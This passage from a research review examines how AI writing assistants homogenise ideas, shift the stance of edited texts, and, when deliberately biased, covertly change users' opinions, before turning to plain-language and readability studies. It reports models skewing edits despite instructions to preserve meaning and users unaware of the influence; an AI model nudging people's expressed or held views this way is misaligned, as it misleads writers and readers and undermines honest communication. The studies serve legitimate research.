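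Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied a much larger sample in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, comparing personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release by 372,793 university applicants. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, says they applied to four US universities. After the release, vocabulary became more varied, but the sentences within each essay became more similar in content, and so did whole essays. This fits the finding that vocabulary at the CHI conference has widened, and shows that more varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied ideas.

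A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT. For example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which may have changed what applicants chose to write about, and the trend Moon and colleagues found was strongest among minority applicants. They therefore also ran three controlled experiments, which confirmed that using AI widens vocabulary while narrowing ideas.

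Moon and colleagues also found that raters judged the later essays more creative, and that the richer vocabulary explained why. The effect persisted even when raters considered many essays together. Managers who read a stack of well-written proposals may likewise fail to notice that the proposals all make the same suggestion.

### When people ask a model for ideas

*Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023) reports an online experiment in which some participants got ideas from AI before writing stories. Their stories were individually more creative but less varied as a group. Each writer gained from using AI, so none had a reason to stop for the sake of variety.

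Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports that Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed earlier experiments on creative tasks with and without ChatGPT. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one experiment, people had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. Several ChatGPT users, working separately, chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the group without AI. Another experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, possibly because its task left little room for variety.

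The researchers attribute part of the overlap to people typing similar requests, since a model that receives the same request repeatedly draws on the same set of likely answers. A compulsory house tool could increase the overlap when staff ask it for options or a first draft, because it adds the same standing instructions to everyone's requests, while volunteers' requests contain only their own wording.

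Buying AI tools from several suppliers might not do much to keep ideas from converging. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 different chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

### How large is the effect on average?

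Two teams have pooled the experiments' results into overall estimates, a method called meta-analysis. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenisation effect. It held up in checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as *d* = 0.334, so output made with AI was about a third of a standard deviation more alike. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI users would be higher than a random score from the people working alone about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

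The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem than when they could answer freely. Dolan's examples are improving public transport for the first and listing unusual uses for a paperclip for the second. People probably rely more on a model's suggestions when they need a workable answer. Most office documents deal with defined problems, so the stronger effect is probably the more relevant one when staff use AI to find options.

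Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, estimated a much larger effect. People working with AI produced ideas that were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse but slightly more creative, by 0.27. The diversity estimate combines only six results from four studies with 1,017 participants, and two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The results also vary widely, and leaving out one outlier reduces the estimate to 0.66. De Rooij and Biskjaer had ten times as many results and another year of research to draw on, so their estimate is the better guide to the average.

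### When AI ideas add variety

One large experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Participants first ranked a set of example ideas. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants in the same group, while others saw a mix that included a few or many ChatGPT ideas. Each answer then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

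Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas than the group that saw none. A random pair of their ideas would differ more than a random pair from that group roughly 63 to 66% of the time. Their ideas were no more creative, however. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference.

The comparison group probably explains this. People who saw only each other's ideas gave increasingly similar answers as the chain went on. In the groups that saw many AI ideas, variety held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly reset the convergence by introducing something nobody in the group had thought of. In most other experiments, the comparison group is people working alone, who have no one to copy.

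Colleagues read each other's work, so their ideas may already have converged before their organisation introduces AI. A model that adds a few outside ideas to a shared list could then widen the discussion. But participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment only saw ideas that the team had generated in advance, and then had to write their own. They couldn't ask the model for an answer and submit it. With compulsory rewriting, people write first and the model then revises their text, so the practice offers little of the benefit found in this experiment.

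Holzner and colleagues used this experiment to compare the creativity of people and AI but did not include it in their estimate of diversity. Including it would probably have brought the estimate closer to zero.

### From experiments to workplaces

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. In Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis, business participants' ideas became less diverse by 0.87 standard deviations, close to the overall figure, but the margin of error is wide enough to include zero. That estimate combines two results from a single experiment, which recruited 355 people through an online platform, not a firm. Another study in the review recruited 56 people through a company to come up with ideas on sustainability, but it contributed ratings of how novel the ideas were, not how much they differed from each other.

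On average, using AI did not make the business participants more creative, but it made people without relevant expertise considerably more so. If that holds up, specialists who must use AI for ideas could end up with less varied ideas and little gain in creativity. The estimate for business participants is imprecise, so AI may have made them modestly more or less creative.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked at studies of convergence outside the laboratory, which compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Variety had fallen by a small but significant amount. These studies can't rule out other changes over the same period as the cause, but they include people who could choose their own tools, deadlines and subjects, which participants in short experiments usually can't.

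Convergence may continue after people stop using AI. In a few of the studies, participants used a model and then did a new creative task, and their answers to the new task were also more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare this to fixation, in which people who have seen an example find it hard to move away from it. They told Dolan that the evidence is preliminary.

If the effect is real, an organisation could not fully protect its most important decisions by exempting the related documents from the house tool, because the people writing them would still use it for everything else. They would carry over more from a tool they asked for options every day, which would show them many examples to fixate on, than from one that only shortened their sentences, which would show them hardly any new ideas.

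## Does writing with AI change the opinions people express and hold?

Writing with AI changes the opinion readers find in a text, often without the writer noticing. It is less clear whether it also changes what the writer believes, because the main experiments on belief used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased.

The pump memo shows why the opinion in the text, the opinion readers attribute to the writer, and the opinion the writer holds need separate measurements. The memo's stance changes from a refusal to no position. The manager's impression of what the engineer thinks may not change in the same way, since readers also judge by tone and fluency. The engineer's belief may stay the same or drift towards the version that went out. Researchers can score the text, ask readers about the writer's opinion, or survey the writer afterwards, but a shift on one measure doesn't guarantee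 a shift on the others.

### Edits that lean to one side

Models tend to shift a text's stance even when told to keep its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, and asked them to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning.

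To score stance, the team built five classifiers for each topic. Each compares a text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average embedding of human texts against, and returns a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The team averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. Their main results exclude rewrites that landed on the opposite side from the original, because the team reasoned that nobody would post them. Including those rewrites gave similar results.

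Gemma 3, a Google model, shifted the posts it improved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models showed similar patterns. The topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the shift can't be purely partisan. Part of it may be a general tendency towards positive wording, which scores as support whatever the subject. The models' own opinions account for some of the rest. When the team asked each model for a statement on each topic, the correlation between its answers and its editing bias was 0.41, which corresponds to about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits were not.

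A constant push in one direction makes writers who already lean that way firmer and their opponents milder. If editing adds 0.05 to every score, a supporter at 0.80 moves to 0.85, while an opponent at 0.20 moves to 0.25, closer to the middle. A tool that leaned towards approving projects would strengthen memos in favour and weaken memos against, even if it reversed no one's conclusion.

A single instruction can create a lean like this. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X in which the Grok model adds context to posts. On abortion, the context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the team traced the difference to one of X's guidelines for the model. A house style guide contains many such instructions, and any of them could have a similar side effect.

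### Writers who seem surer than they are

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied what human readers conclude about a writer, which classifier scores don't measure. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs. The writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

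Participants edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, without any mention of AI. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions (4.3 elsewhere in the paper) and 7.8 points more confident than the same people's unaided writing did. They also made writers seem slightly less open to changing their minds, more optimistic and less angry. The largest increase, 23.4 points, was in how informative the paragraphs seemed.

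Two findings suggest that AI does more than help people express firm views they already hold. When asked whether they would accept AI making their political stances seem more extreme, writers gave an average answer of 35 out of 100. Readers' impressions also matched what the writers reported about themselves less closely when AI had helped with the text. The writers' approval was therefore a poor check on accuracy, which is a problem for any drafting pipeline whose main safeguard is the author's approval.

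Ratings also became more uniform on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points, mainly because AI helped hesitant writers most. Writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 for those at the 90th. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because a paragraph that scored low partly by chance will tend to have a higher-rated counterpart. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall in the standard deviation.

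Suppose that, without AI, one engineer's memo would score 40 for confidence and a colleague's would score 85. With gains like these, the scores become 58 and 88, and the gap shrinks from 45 points to about 29. A manager reading both memos then has less reason to ask which engineer has inspected the pump. On the other hand, readers would take a tentative author's sound objection more seriously. The odds of readers taking a writer for a native English speaker were also about four times as high with AI.

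The distortion was smaller when the writer gave the model a full paragraph. Across the 20 attributes rated on a 100-point scale, ratings moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model saw only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it saw bullet points. With a full paragraph, they moved by 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" it and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. A house tool that reworks finished memos belongs at the lower end of this range, though staff required to use it might be tempted to type a few bullet points and let it write the rest.

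The main analysis leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph. Under a mandate they could not use it instead, but Röttger and colleagues got much the same results with those cases included. The stakes are a bigger difference, since someone who has to sign off a water plant would probably check the wording more carefully than a paid volunteer explaining a view on immigration.

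### Why did another group's essays turn neutral?

Abdulhai and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in an experiment separate from their work on student essays. They asked 100 US adults to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

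The team assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Of the 55 with access, 27 relied on it heavily and 28 generated little or none of their text with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. People without a strong view on money and happiness may be the most willing to let the model write their essay, in which case they would have written something neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as the people without access did, the increase among everyone with access would be about 34%, which is half the increase among heavy users and much harder to distinguish from chance.

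Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI-written essays fail to convey what their users think. Their evidence is thin, because they asked writers how well the essay reflected their views but not what those views were. Heavy users did say that the essay was less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with it as everyone else.

Self-selection could explain the entire difference between heavy users and the rest. If it doesn't, the studies may conflict for other reasons related to their designs.

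| | What the model received | Topics | How stance was scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | A position, as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph | 100 political propositions | Human readers, 0 to 100 | Stances seemed more extreme |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Whatever the writer chose to type | One open question | GPT-4o: for, against or neutral | More neutral essays among heavy users |
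| Tsirtsis and colleagues | A human-written post or argument | 13 contested topics | Classifiers, 0 to 1 | Shifts towards one side, depending on the topic |

The most likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model a side to argue, even if only as a number, while heavy users in the essay experiment could start from the question alone. Models tend to hedge on open questions. When one participant asked GPT-4o mini how money leads to happiness, which invites a one-sided answer, the reply still began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". The student essays on self-driving cars also fit this explanation, because those students had already taken sides and some of the models' edits made their essays firmer. A direct test would have the same people write on the same question, with and without telling the model their position first.

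The questions also differ. "It depends" is a natural answer to whether money leads to happiness, but an awkward response to the proposition that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. Abdulhai and colleagues asked only one question, so they can't tell whether their result comes from the model's habits or from the subject. The average over 100 propositions could hide some on which AI made people sound milder.

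Using a model as the judge probably explains less. GPT-4o had to choose between three labels, so an essay confidently arguing that money helps only up to a point would count as neutral, while a human reader might find its author very confident. Both results could then be true of the same text. But in the larger study, writers who seemed more confident to readers also tended to seem more extreme, with a correlation of 0.60. The classifiers in the social media study also show that automatic scoring doesn't always find neutrality.

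Staff would use a compulsory tool both to revise their own text and to write new text. A model with no instructions about tone would probably make an engineer's refusal to approve the plant more forceful. If asked to write a paper on whether to replace the pump, the same model would be more likely to produce a balanced discussion with no recommendation.

### Do these texts persuade readers?

Röttger and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. In the first, 802 new readers played a trust game. In each round they received 20p and chose how much to give a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and that the author could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the second, 7,996 readers stated their view on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point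 scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the author's position than the human ones.

Röttger and colleagues had chosen the pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most and least. The advantage in trust was 2.49p for the most distorted pairs and 0.58p for the least distorted. The advantage in persuasion was 2.87 points for the most distorted pairs and not significant for the least distorted. The researchers infer that distortion, rather than AI help as such, causes the effects.

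That inference is a little too strong. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is easy to improve on. The measure of distortion also includes clarity and informativeness, so readers may have been responding to better explained reasons rather than a bolder stance. All the AI paragraphs in these two experiments started from bullet points, so they are weak evidence about a tool that only rewrites finished documents.

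### What writers believe after using a biased assistant

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured writers' own beliefs in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They built a writing program with autocomplete suggestions from a model that they had assigned a side. For example, when a participant writing about the death penalty began "In my view", the program suggested a constitutional argument for making it illegal, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

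*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs of two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions in favour of testing, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third wrote without suggestions but first read a fixed list of the AI's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated subjects to disguise the study's purpose.

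People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. These people chose to refuse, so they may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests that an organisation can't rely on people to protect their beliefs by rejecting the suggested wording.

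The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. An early version of the paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributed part of the influence to people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes only that having the biased arguments fresh in mind doesn't fully explain the effect. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to isolate a mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall.

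For the second experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,097 people weeks before the writing task to compare each person's opinion before and after. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the assistant leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it to others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Röttger and colleagues' warnings about distortion likewise had no reliable effect on how often writers edited or preferred the AI's text.

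Most people didn't notice the bias. About three-quarters of those with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The experiments show how a writing assistant can affect opinions when it is deliberately biased, but they don't estimate the effect of an ordinary house tool with no instructions to persuade. An organisation would come closer to the experimental conditions if it loaded its tool with approved positions and let the tool suggest sentences as staff wrote. The researchers also measured attitudes only in the short term. Months of compulsory use might deepen the shift, or staff might grow tired of the suggestions and stop reading them.

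### Judging sentences instead of thinking of them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives one account of how suggestions shape opinions. Three of its four authors also worked on the belief experiments, so it is not an independent check on them. The researchers had 19 people use an assistant that took one side to write about whether social media is good for society, then interviewed each person while replaying the session on screen.

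The suggestions appeared after people had paused for a second or two, which is when writers normally work out their next point. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." People asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is a much easier test to pass than whether it was what they had wanted to say. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People then reworked the accepted text in their own voice and added personal examples, but often kept its main point. Even rejected suggestions could set the subject, since some people went on to argue against them.

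Participants felt in control throughout because they could refuse or change any sentence, but they had no say in which ideas they were given to judge.

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question, in which participants wrote with a positive assistant, a critical one or none. Those with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the essay, about two of them typed by the writer.

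These word counts are correlations, and part of the link comes from writers influencing the model, which continues whatever they have begun. That influence can't explain why people with the positive assistant wrote about different topics from people with the critical one. Essays written with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than unaided essays. Bhat and colleagues caution that their assistant was opinionated and interrupted often, so the effect may be weaker with more neutral tools.

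If this account is right, the timing of the AI's help matters a great deal. An engineer who writes a memo and then runs it through the house tool has already thought the problem through, so the tool can distort the memo without changing what the engineer believes. But an assistant that suggests sentences in a blank document does so while the engineer is still deciding what the problem is. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts.

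### When everyone reads edited text

A compulsory tool could also change people's beliefs by changing what they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this by adding an AI to the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. In the model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see around them, and the AI edits each opinion before anyone else sees it. The mathematical analysis assumes that the AI edits everyone's opinions, which fits a mandate better than social media.

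In this model, opinions run from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight people give to their starting opinion. The AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the one opinion it leaves unchanged and *m* is the share of the original that survives. If everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and ν = 1, one edit raises 0.5 to 0.55. After reading the edited texts, everyone moves to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. The AI then edits 0.54 up to 0.586, people read that, and opinions eventually settle at about 0.64. That is a shift of 0.14, nearly three times the effect of a single edit, although nobody has learned anything new. In the researchers' simulations on real social networks, small biases also grew as they spread.

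The growth depends on how much people rely on each other. With λ = 0.5, opinions in the same example settle at about 0.545, a slightly smaller shift than one edit alone would cause. An engineer who has inspected the pump would give more weight to that evidence than to colleagues' memos. The tool's lean would have more effect on the opinion of a manager who knows the plant only through memos.

The model also assumes that readers take every edited text at face value. Staff who know that all memos pass through the same tool could correct for its bias, but they would first have to find out which way it leans. Asking the tool for its opinion would not tell them, as the edits on atheism show.

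## Does plain language help readers, and do readability scores measure it?

If a house style reduces the variety of ideas and opinions in an organisation, the best argument for it is that readers understand the result more easily. They usually do when a careful person does the rewriting. Jurors, contract readers and even lawyers understand and remember more of a plain version than of the original. But the gain bears little relation to the readability score. Writers can lower a text's score by six school grades without helping readers, and explaining how one point leads to another can raise the score even when it helps readers.

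### What plain-language rules require

In 2010 the US Congress defined plain writing as writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and follows best practice for its subject and intended audience, according to *Requirements for plain writing*. The *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires it only in documents that people need to get a federal benefit or file taxes, that describe a federal service, or that explain how to comply with a federal requirement. Regulations are exempt. Internal memos don't fit these descriptions, so an agency that puts its memos through a plain-language tool does so by choice.

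The international plain language standard, ISO 24495-1, dates from 2023. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists its four principles: readers get what they need, can easily find it, can easily understand it and can easily use it. Much of the work comes before sentence editing. ISO's (2023) contents list begins with identifying the readers, their purpose and their reading context, then moves to choosing content and planning headings. ISO's *Plain language* (2023) describes documents for the general public as the standard's widest use but also includes technical writing.

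Neither the Act nor the standard sets a maximum reading grade. Organisations add one because a computer can check it in seconds, whereas checking understanding takes a comprehension test, a set of questions that measures what readers understood rather than how easy they found the text. The grade is a proxy metric, a measure used in place of the thing that matters because it is easy to take.

### How to lower a reading grade by deleting "because"

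J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues derived the best-known grade formula in 1975 for US Navy personnel, by revising an earlier formula by Rudolf Flesch:

Grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so 8 means that a typical 13- or 14-year-old should be able to read the text. A water plant's log might contain this 20-word entry: "The operators closed the main valve at noon on Monday because pressure in the second pump fell far below normal." It has 29 syllables, or 1.45 per word, which gives a grade of 7.8 + 17.11 − 15.59, or 9.3.

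If we split the sentence in two, each new sentence has 10 words: "The operators closed the main valve at noon on Monday. The pressure in the second pump fell far below normal." Halving the sentence length lowers the grade by 0.39 × 10, or 3.9. Replacing "because" with "The" removes one syllable, which lowers the grade by another 0.6, so the new grade is 4.8.

In the original entry, low pressure is the reason the operators closed the valve. Someone reading the new one could easily conclude that closing the valve caused the pressure drop, and blame the operators. The accurate original misses the sixth-to-eighth-grade target in Georgia's sample rules, while the misleading new one scores well below it. A good editor could still split the sentence by putting the pressure drop first and starting the second sentence with "For that reason".

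### Jurors and rewritten instructions

Courts are a good place to study comprehension because jurors must act on what the judge tells them. *Jury Instructions*, by Steele and Thornburg, describes the study that did most to identify which features of legal prose are hard to understand. In 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow asked 35 people on jury duty in Maryland to explain 14 standard instructions in their own words. The Charrows identified the features that caused errors, rewrote the instructions without them, and tested the new versions on 48 other jurors. Comprehension improved by 35% overall, and by 93% for an instruction on agency, the law on when one person is responsible for another's acts. Instructions about difficult concepts improved too, which is evidence against the common defence that jurors struggle because the law itself is difficult.

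The features that confused jurors included passives, misplaced phrases, nouns made from verbs and multiple negatives. Randall (2019) reports two studies in which people understood jury instructions better with fewer passives and less legalese. The paper gives a real example of multiple negatives: "Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." The sentence has three negative elements, "mis-", "not" and "un-", but at five words it would pass a 20-word limit.

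Steele and Thornburg then ran their own test with 60 people waiting for jury service in Dallas. Each person heard five instructions once, some in the standard wording and some rewritten, and explained each into a tape recorder. The researchers scored only the legally important points. People explained 12.85% of these points correctly after hearing the standard wording and 24.59% after hearing the rewritten one. The share nearly doubled, but people still missed or misstated about three-quarters of the points. Explaining a text after hearing it once is hard, so people with a written copy would probably do better.

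Amiram Elwork, James Alfini and Bruce Sales found that rewriting the jury instructions for a murder case a second time improved understanding almost as much as the first rewrite did. They showed 314 volunteers in Nebraska a video of a judge reading instructions. For the murder case, people answered 51% of questions correctly with the standard instructions, 66% with the first rewrite and 80% with the second. They also showed trials to 18 juries, which deliberated to a verdict. Jurors who had used the standard instructions then answered 40% of questions correctly, and those who had used the rewritten ones 78%, so discussion evidently didn't make up for unclear instructions. In another of the team's experiments, people who heard the standard instructions did no better than people who heard none.

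These results apply better to the readers of a compulsory house style than to its writers. Like jurors receiving a judge's instructions, staff don't choose the wording of the memos they receive. But the people who rewrote the jury instructions were researchers who cared about the meaning, and Steele and Thornburg went through numerous drafts before they were satisfied that theirs still stated the law correctly. An official with a deadline and a target reading grade has much less reason to do that.

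### Contracts, and sentences inside sentences

In 1994, Michael Masson and Mary Anne Waldron redrafted contracts in stages and gave the versions to people without legal training to see which changes improved comprehension. Removing archaic and redundant terms did little by itself. Simpler words and sentence structures helped, but defining the legal terms added little more. Even with the plainest versions, people failed to understand a good deal, partly because the law sometimes conflicted with what they already believed about it.

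Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson looked more closely at sentence structure in 2022. According to the abstract that beSpacific reposted, they analysed about 10 million words to compare contracts with nine other genres of English. The contracts used rare jargon, passives and centre-embedded clauses (clauses placed in the middle of another) far more often. An example of centre-embedding is "The pump that the contractor whom the council hired last year installed has failed." The reader has to keep the pump and then the contractor in mind until their verbs arrive. "Last year the council hired a contractor to install the pump. It has failed" gives the same facts and keeps each verb next to its subject.

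In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of the excerpts with these features, and centre-embedding hurt recall the most. Legal definitions often cause centre-embedding, because drafters tend to put them in the middle of the sentence that uses the term. MIT reports that readers' performance improved most when the researchers used straightforward sentences and defined terms separately. *What did I sign*, a related study of contracts, found that passives hurt recall less than centre-embedding did. House styles usually prioritise the active voice, so they may be concentrating on the smaller problem.

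Martínez, Mollica and Gibson conclude that poor writing, rather than specialised concepts, drives the difficulty of legal language, but their results support a weaker claim. Non-lawyers recalled about 38% of the legalese and 45 to 50% of the plain versions, so they lost at least half of the content either way. Style explains only a modest part of that loss, though concepts don't explain all the rest, because nobody recalls all of any text.

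Lawyers also recalled more of the simplified text, with MIT News reporting more than 50%, compared with about 45% of the legalese. Martínez (2023) adds that lawyers preferred the simplified contracts and rated them as equally enforceable.

*Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, by the contract-drafting specialist at Adams Drafting, criticizes the test excerpts for leaving out phrases such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless", which lawyers fight over because they attach legal consequences to them. The researchers couldn't have included such phrases, since the plain version would arguably have meant something different. This limits the study, and the same limit applies to any field where a stock phrase has a settled meaning. Experiments on plain language compare texts with the same content, so they can't show what happens when simpler wording changes the content.

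Readability scores give a different picture of contracts. *The Readability of Contracts* (2024) covers 2 million contracts and disputes that there is a readability crisis, because the median scores of consumer agreements are close to those of everyday reading. Some of the disagreement may come from the two studies' different samples. The formulas also don't measure how clauses fit together, so a contract could match a newspaper on word and sentence length and still be much harder to follow.

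### Rewriting to a score

The Navy, for which Kincaid's team devised its formula, also paid for a thorough test of whether writing for a lower score helps readers. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test in three ways. One version replaced uncommon words with simple ones, another broke the text into simple sentences, which cut the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8, and the third did both. The average grade level fell from 11.5 to 10.1 with easier words, to 7.3 with simpler sentences and to 5.5 with both.

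Recruits, most of them aged 17 to 20, then read one version under four sets of conditions.

| Task | Recruits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the questions, then the passage, then answer | 230 | Easier words raised scores from 60.0% to 63.3% |
| Answer against the clock with the passage in view | 571 | Easier words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| Fill in every fifth word of the passage | 124 | No significant effect; full simplification added 1.5 points |
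| Read the passage, then answer from memory | 244 | Easier words raised weaker readers' scores by 13%; stronger readers gained almost nothing |

Simpler sentences lowered the readability grade most but produced no significant gain in any of the four. Easier words lowered it least but were the only change that helped. When Duffy and U'Ren made both changes, recruits generally did worse than with easier words alone.

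The formula still predicted which of the passages were hard. Across the eight original passages, recruits got more answers right where the grade was lower, with a correlation of −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the last. Duffy and U'Ren think that short words and sentences accompany easy writing but don't make it easy. Conscientious writers keep their sentences short, but they also organise the material well and give examples. If an editor only shortens the sentences of a badly organised memo, its score improves but it stays badly organised.

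The experiments are better evidence against obeying a formula than against plain language. Their limit of two phrases per sentence is stricter than any sensible house style, and it produced choppy prose. In one original passage, Spanish soldiers slip out of a city at night and congratulate themselves on escaping an attack. The revised version makes "They might well have congratulated themselves" a complete sentence and puts the escape in the next one. The recruits also had little reason to care about the content of the test passages.

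Readers' own impressions are an unreliable substitute for a readability score. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* reports that people rated simplified health texts as easier than the originals, averaging 2.55 against 2.28 on a four-point scale. On a true-or-false test after reading, those given the simplified texts did significantly better on only one of five questions, with 78% correct against 52%. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the same group had led on that question before reading anything, by 59% to 33%, so both groups improved by 19 points. Readers of the simplified text did score higher on a multiple-choice question, by 57% to 37%. People can therefore find a text easier without learning much more from it than from the original.

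### Readers who already know the subject

A writer can also help readers by stating why one thing follows from another, defining a term, or adding a heading that announces the topic, which often makes a document longer. In *Beyond Readability*, researchers expanded a patient's visit notes from 326 words to 1,219 to make them more coherent, and people recalled significantly more. The same kind of revision had no clear benefit for a document about a clinical trial. Median recall rose from 9.0 to 10.5 points, but people made as many errors as before.

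Filling the gaps in a text doesn't help all readers equally. In 1996, Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch gave secondary-school students one of four versions of a science text, which differed in how clearly they connected sentences and sections. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the explicit versions. Students who knew a lot did better with the least explicit version, but only on tasks that required understanding, such as drawing inferences, solving problems and sorting key terms. The researchers think gaps make knowledgeable readers work out the connections from what they already know, which deepens their understanding. Beginners can't fill the gaps, so they miss the connections.

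This is a weak reason to leave specialists' documents alone. Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara found in a 2007 study of college students that gaps helped only knowledgeable readers who were less skilled at reading. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the explicit text, and most professionals are probably more like them. The students were also learning from a textbook passage, while an engineer reading a colleague's memo usually wants to find one fact and act on it.

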